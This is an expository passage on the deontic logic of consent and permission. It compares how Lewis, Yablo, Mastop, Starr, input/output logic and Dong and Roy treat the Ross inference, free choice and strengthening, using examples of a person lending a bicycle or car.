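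The most natural idea is to list the requirements in force and strike out whichever one conflicts with the permission, but the result then depends on how the requirements are listed. Ana's requirements might be "Leave the bicycle" and "Leave the car". If we strike out the first, $n$ and $a$ are permissible, as they should be. But the same set $\{n\}$ also results from "Leave the bicycle" and "Take the car only if you take the bicycle". If we strike out "Leave the bicycle" here, Ben may take both vehicles.

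Lewis doubts that any rule will settle every case. In an example he borrows from Thomas Cornides, a child may play only after doing homework, and may watch television only if the child also plays. A parent then says, "You may watch television and not do your homework." Whether the child may now watch television without playing depends on which of the two rules the parent has relaxed, and the parent may not have decided.

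### Subtracting a prohibition

Yablo (2011), in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, proposes that permitting $A$ subtracts the prohibition on $A$ from the requirements in force. What remains depends on why each world was impermissible. A world stays impermissible if it was impermissible for a reason that could have held even if the Slave had obeyed the prohibition on $A$.

In $ac$, Ben takes the car, which he could have done without taking the bicycle, so $ac$ stays impermissible. In $a$, the only thing wrong was that he took the bicycle, so $a$ becomes permissible. The rule therefore gives $\{n, a\}$. Under the same rule, the Slave must still work on Saturday and stay out of the wine cellar.

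The rule is less successful with wrongs that Ben can commit only by borrowing the bicycle, such as keeping it for a month. "Ben keeps the borrowed bicycle for a month" can't be true if he never borrows it, so the rule removes this reason along with the prohibition, and the month-long loan becomes permissible. Restating the reason as "Ana goes without her bicycle for a month", which could happen without Ben, doesn't solve the problem. She also goes without it during an ordinary afternoon's loan, and if that counted as a reason, her consent wouldn't permit that loan either. We need to know how long Ana meant the loan to last, and we can't work that out by subtraction.

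Yablo's rule explains free choice. If Ana says "You may take the bicycle or the car", she cancels the prohibition on doing either, and $a$ and $c$ both become permissible. Unfortunately, taking both ($ac$) also becomes permissible, even if Ana had previously said "Never take both". Everything wrong with taking both entails that Ben takes the bicycle or the car, so no reason against it remains.

However we arrive at the set $\{n, a\}$, Lewis's truth condition for permission sentences determines which reports are correct. Like weak permission, it requires only one suitable world, so the Ross inference is valid, while free choice and strengthening fail, as in standard deontic logic.

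This causes a problem for Lewis's rule for granting permissions. Suppose Ana has already lent Ben the bicycle and now tells him, "You may take the bicycle or the car." The sentence was true before she said it, so on Lewis's rule the permissible set doesn't change. But she has offered him the car. Yablo discusses similar cases and suggests we could treat her as if she had first forbidden both and then permitted one or the other. This lets Ben take the car, but again it also lets him take both.

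### Permissions as updates

In update semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a state when someone accepts it. A state supports a sentence if updating the state with that sentence changes nothing. Premises entail a conclusion if updating any state with the premises produces a state that supports the conclusion. These definitions don't mention truth, so they can apply to orders and grants of permission.

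In *Norm Performatives and Deontic Logic*, Mastop (2011) uses this method to develop von Wright's late view that deontic logic concerns rational norm-giving. The state is a norm system, which records known facts, duties and rights. A right pairs a person or group, in given circumstances, with a set of outcomes that they may bring about. When Ana lends Ben the bicycle, she adds a right for Ben to bring about $\{a, ac\}$, the set of worlds where $A$ is true. This right lets him see to it that either $a$ or $ac$ comes about, but doesn't entitle him to choose which.

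On this account, someone who is permitted to bring about a set of outcomes is also permitted to bring about any set that contains it.

- The set for "bicycle or car" is $\{a, c, ac\}$, which includes $\{a, ac\}$. Ben already has that permission, so the Ross inference is valid.
- If Ana grants only "bicycle or car", Ben has a right to $\{a, c, ac\}$. No right to the smaller set $\{a, ac\}$ follows, so free choice fails.
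- The set for "bicycle and car" is $\{ac\}$, which doesn't include $\{a, ac\}$, so strengthening fails.

These verdicts match those of standard deontic logic. Mastop then offers another treatment of "or", in which each disjunct contributes its own set. Granting "bicycle or car" now adds a right to $\{a, ac\}$ and another to $\{c, ac\}$, so Ben may do either. The Ross inference fails because, if Ben has been lent only the bicycle, granting "bicycle or car" would add a new right. Strengthening still fails. Replacement of logical equivalents now fails too, because "Ben takes the bicycle and the car, or the bicycle without the car" contributes $\{ac\}$ and $\{a\}$ separately, although it is logically equivalent to "Ben takes the bicycle".

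Mastop motivates this treatment with the example of a child whose mother says "Clean up your room or do your homework". The child starts on the homework, but the father tells the child to stop and clean the room. The child can protest that Mum left the choice open. If free choice were only a guess about what the mother had in mind, the father's order could surprise the child, but the child would have no grounds for complaint.

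In both versions, Ana adds a right to a list. The versions differ only in the clause for "or", and that difference reverses the verdicts on the Ross inference and free choice.

Other inferences depend on further principles about rights. Suppose you may open a window, and opening it will cool the room. In Mastop's system, your permission is compatible with a prohibition on cooling the room, because the cooling is a causal consequence of what you may do and not part of its result. The system doesn't include the principle that whatever is causally necessary is permitted, but a footnote describes it as a possible addition. Together with your permission to open the window, it would imply that you may open the window and let the room cool. The argument from duties in the discussion of consent gives a reason to want some such principle, since you can't use your permission without cooling the room.

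Mastop's rights also involve more than Ana's consent requires. Following von Wright, he holds that a person who gives permission undertakes not to let others prevent its use. So if Ben may bring about one outcome and Carla may bring about an incompatible one, whoever granted both permissions was inconsistent. But Ana could rationally tell both friends, "You may take the bicycle on Saturday", and let whoever arrives first have it. By consenting, she releases each of them from a duty to her, without promising that the bicycle will still be there.

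### Ranking worlds for each permission

In *Expressing permission*, Starr (2016) uses a more elaborate record of what people may do. A state contains one or more substates, each with some information about the world and two rankings of worlds, one for requirements and one for strong permissions. Updating a state with "You may do $A$" first tests whether the requirements leave room for $A$. If they do, the update keeps every existing substate and adds copies in which the permission ranking places worlds where $A$ is true higher. Because the original substates remain, someone can have permission to borrow the bicycle and also permission not to.

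Suppose no requirements apply to the four worlds. After "You may borrow the bicycle", the state contains its original substate and another that prefers $a$ and $ac$ to $n$ and $c$. We can now ask which further permissions would leave this state unchanged.

"You may take the bicycle or the car" would add a substate preferring $c$ and $ac$, so the Ross inference fails. "You may take the bicycle and the car" would add a substate preferring $ac$ to everything else, so strengthening fails. If Ana instead begins with "You may take the bicycle or the car", she adds both the bicycle and car rankings. "You may take the car" would then be redundant, so free choice holds.

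Starr's account also handles negation well. "You may not take the bicycle or the car" reverses the preferences that the corresponding permission would have introduced, and so forbids both. Starr also discusses speakers who add "but I won't tell you which". The hearer then doesn't know which of two possible states to adopt, one with the bicycle permission and one with the car permission. Neither permission holds in both states, which seems right when Ana lets Ben have one of the vehicles but won't tell him which until Friday.

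Starr's logic also blocks other upward inferences. In one example, a mobster tells his assistant Monica that she may inject a prisoner with a poison together with its antidote. It doesn't seem to follow that she may inject him with the poison. In Starr's semantics, permission for the combination creates a preference only for worlds with both injections. "Monica may inject him with poison" would add a different ranking, so it doesn't follow from the original permission.

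But the same rule stops the ex-smoker at the border from concluding that he may bring in his liquor. The report that Monica may inject the poison could also be true but misleading, like the report that the surgical patient consented to anaesthesia. Starr's semantics counts the report about Monica as not entailed, which is reasonable if the question is what her boss has expressly allowed.

Starr's "may" is also poorly suited to modelling consent. Before Ana speaks, Ben must leave the bicycle alone. In that state, "You may borrow the bicycle" fails the check against the requirements, and the semantics eliminates all the information in every substate instead of lifting the ban. Ana would first need some other operation to withdraw the requirement, and that operation would face Lewis's problem of how to enlarge the permissible set when someone permits a forbidden act.

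### Deriving permissions from a list

Lewis complained that different lists of requirements can produce the same permissible worlds. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre began developing around 2000, starts from the list. It represents a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what the norm requires or permits under it, and derives what the norms yield in given circumstances. A new permission can then have different effects on two lists that allow the same worlds, and if the lawmaker actually issued the norms on one of them, we have a reason to use that one.

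On one definition, something is permitted if it follows from the obligations together with a single explicit permission. Suppose Ben must lock the shed and Ana has said he may borrow the bicycle. Then he may borrow the bicycle and lock the shed. He may also borrow the bicycle or the car, because the original versions of the logic close their results under logical consequence. It doesn't follow that he may borrow both, and an explicit permission to borrow the bicycle or the car wouldn't yield permission to borrow the car. Because the definition uses explicit permissions one at a time, separate permissions for the bicycle and the car don't combine into permission to borrow both.

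The old ban must be removed from the list. Otherwise we would derive consequences from "Ben leaves the bicycle" and "Ben borrows the bicycle" together. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Ben would be permitted to do anything. Removing a ban is easy when it is a separate item, but if the only item is "Leave my things alone", someone has to decide whether Ana has repealed it or made an exception to it.

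Makinson and van der Torre also define a kind of permission that protects people against new prohibitions. Roughly, an act is permitted in this sense if forbidding it would also forbid something already permitted. If Ben may borrow the bicycle, he is also permitted to borrow the bicycle or the car, since a ban on borrowing either one would cover the bicycle. The argument from duties relies on the same reasoning, which also supports the Ross inference.

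Dropping closure under consequence avoids the Ross inference. Maya Olszewski, Xavier Parent and van der Torre have studied systems for permission that do this. If we keep only replacement of logical equivalents, permission to borrow the bicycle no longer yields permission to borrow the bicycle or the car. Strengthening still fails, but so does free choice. Adding free choice as a separate rule would bring back strengthening, as it does in any system with replacement.

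### Actions that change legal relations

Hohfeld understood a power as an ability to change duties and privileges, which suggests a logic with operators for legal actions. An older approach, due to Lars Lindahl and others, defines a power as a kind of permission. On this approach, for example, one person has a power to give another a duty if the first is permitted to see to it that the other has the duty. Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, object that this confuses what someone *can* do in law with what they are *allowed* to do.

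Under German contract law, for example, an agent can have the power to make a purchase without having permission to make it. Someone hires an agent to buy supplies for her house and tells him to spend no more than 500 euros. If he buys goods for 600 euros in her name, the sale is valid and she owes the shop 600 euros, although he has broken his agreement with her.

The same can happen with consent. Suppose Ana puts her sister in charge of lending out the bicycle but tells her not to lend it to Ben. If her sister nevertheless has the authority to lend it to him, and does so, then Ben may borrow the bicycle even though the sister has wronged Ana by consenting.

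Dong and Roy rank worlds separately for each pair of people, so one ranking concerns Ben's duties to Ana, and another might concern his duties to Carla. This fits consent well, since Ana can release Ben only from duties to herself. Permission is weak, meaning that Ben may do something, as far as Ana is concerned, if he has no duty to her not to do it.

A legal change has its own small model of one or more ranked actions. Each action has a precondition and may alter legal facts, such as whether a fine is due. To apply the change, we pair each world with every action whose precondition it meets. We then rank the pairs by their actions, using the old ranking of worlds only to break ties.

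In the contract example, the initial ranking for what the buyer owes the shop has at its top the world where she neither has the goods nor pays. The agent's purchase includes a ranking of actions that reverses this order, so the world where the buyer has the goods and pays becomes the best, and she now has a duty to pay. Dong and Roy represent the agent's breach separately, by making it true after the purchase that a violation has occurred. An action is permitted if someone can carry it out without such a violation.

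Modelling Ana's consent takes more care. If she simply moves $a$ above $n$, borrowing the bicycle becomes Ben's duty. We want $a$ to be as good as $n$, but the update can never make two worlds equal if one used to be better than the other. It can leave them unranked against each other, though, which is enough. Here is a model with three actions:

- *Yes* has no precondition. This is what Ana actually does.
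- *Leave* applies only to $n$.
- *Borrow* applies only to $a$.

Suppose *leave* and *borrow* both rank above *yes* but are not ranked against each other. After Ana says yes, two of the resulting pairs have nothing ranked above them, $n$ with *leave* and $a$ with *borrow*. Ben has no duty to Ana to leave the bicycle, because he borrows it in one of these pairs, and no duty to borrow it, because he leaves it in the other. He must still leave the car, because he takes it in neither pair.

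On this model, "Ben may take the bicycle or the car" is true and "Ben may take both" is false. Permission to take one or the other doesn't in general imply permission to take the car. We also had to put Lewis's answer into the model by including $a$ and excluding $ac$. The formal method would have worked equally well if we had let *borrow* apply only to $ac$.

Revoking consent is straightforward by comparison. In Dong and Roy's example, a parking officer issues a ticket, which makes a fine due. His superior can cancel the ticket and restore the original situation. An earlier proposal by Réka Markovich represents such acts as public announcements, which eliminate worlds and so can't be undone like this. Ana should be able to withdraw her consent, so a logic of consent needs reversible changes.

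### Why the event blocks nothing by itself

Dong and Roy prove that any statement about what holds after a legal action is equivalent to some statement about how things were before it. Their axioms allow the operator for "after this action" to be moved inward until it applies only to the simplest sentences, where it can be removed. For instance, "After Ana says yes, $A$ and $C$" becomes "After Ana says yes, $A$, and after Ana says yes, $C$". They admit that the resulting statements about duties are too complicated to offer much insight.

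The fate of the Ross inference is easier to see. Write $[y]$ for "after Ana says yes".

1. $PA \rightarrow P(A \vee C)$ is true in every model of the static logic.
2. Updating a model always produces another model of the same kind. So $[y](PA \rightarrow P(A \vee C))$.
3. The operator distributes over "if". So $[y]PA \rightarrow [y]P(A \vee C)$.

If Ana's consent makes it permissible for Ben to borrow the bicycle, then he also has permission to borrow the bicycle or the car. The same argument works for any law of the static logic. The update also cannot make free choice a law, because one possible action changes nothing, so every counterexample to free choice remains after it.

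The update also inherits faults from the static logic. In the parking example, it has the absurd result that the driver, once ticketed, has a duty to the city to park without displaying a permit. Dong and Roy trace this to the static account of conditional obligation, under which everything true at a world is obligatory there if that world has access only to itself. They suggest that one could use their method with a different static logic but leave open whether the result would be plausible.

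*Powers*, however, can behave differently from permissions. On one of Dong and Roy's definitions, someone has the power to establish a legal position only if it doesn't yet hold and she can make it hold. Suppose Ben is already permitted to take the car. Ana can still establish that he may take the bicycle, but not that he may take the bicycle or the car, because that is already true. So her power to permit isn't upward closed, although the permissions it creates are. Dong and Roy adopt this definition because a simpler one would imply that people have power over duties their actions don't affect.

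The argument also applies to Starr's system, even though that system blocks the Ross inference without an independent static logic underneath. The system blocks it by using a test of whether a further grant would be redundant. We can instead check whether a sentence is true in some world at the top of a permission ranking in the same state. After Ana has lent Ben the bicycle, $a$ is at the top of one ranking, and "Ben takes the bicycle or the car" is true in $a$. The disjunctive permission therefore follows when it is read as a weak report.

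Whether these logics stop the unwanted inferences therefore depends on what the state records and what we require of it. The table gives the answer for each system, using that system's own definition of logical consequence.

| What the consent changes | Ross inference | Free choice | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of permissible worlds | valid | fails | fails |
| A list of rights, with the usual "or" | valid | fails | fails |
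| A list of rights, with "or" granting each option | fails | valid | fails |
| Rankings, with a new one for each permission | fails | valid | fails |
| Explicit norms, closed under consequence | valid | fails | fails |
| Explicit norms, closed only under equivalence | fails | fails | fails |
| A ranking of duties owed to one person | valid | fails | fails |

Treating consent as an event helps explain when a permission lapses. Suppose Ana lets Ben take the bicycle or the car but not both, and he takes the bicycle. In Starr's semantics, learning that he took the bicycle removes the worlds where he leaves it, and permission to take the car no longer follows. The example of the dinner guest who may eat or talk seemed to require a permission that lapses in this way.

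### Names and descriptions

None of these systems was built specifically for consent, and none passes all four tests. The versions that pass the first three don't cover the fourth, the substitution of co-referring terms. Starr, Mastop, and Dong and Roy all use propositional languages, as do standard deontic logic and the usual versions of input/output logic, and these languages contain no terms to substitute.

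According to Dong and Roy, a related system by Jan van Eijck and Fengkui Ju can describe sequential and simultaneous actions, but covers only powers to change simple claims about atomic sentences. It therefore leaves out disjunctive permissions and terms.

A propositional system can imitate substitution in one situation. In Lewis's game, permission sentences look only at worlds that are still open. If the bicycle is the most valuable thing in the house in every open world, then "Ben borrows the bicycle" and "Ben borrows the most valuable thing in the house" are true in the same open worlds, so permission for either is permission for both. But if a burglar could still take the bicycle and leave the piano as the most valuable thing, the two sentences are no longer equivalent, even though both descriptions now fit the bicycle.

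Adding names and descriptions would raise a question about time that the static logics didn't face. If Ana says "The plumber may come in" and the firm later replaces Karl with Dora, a logic that models each as an event has to specify whether the first event stored Karl himself or the description "the plumber".
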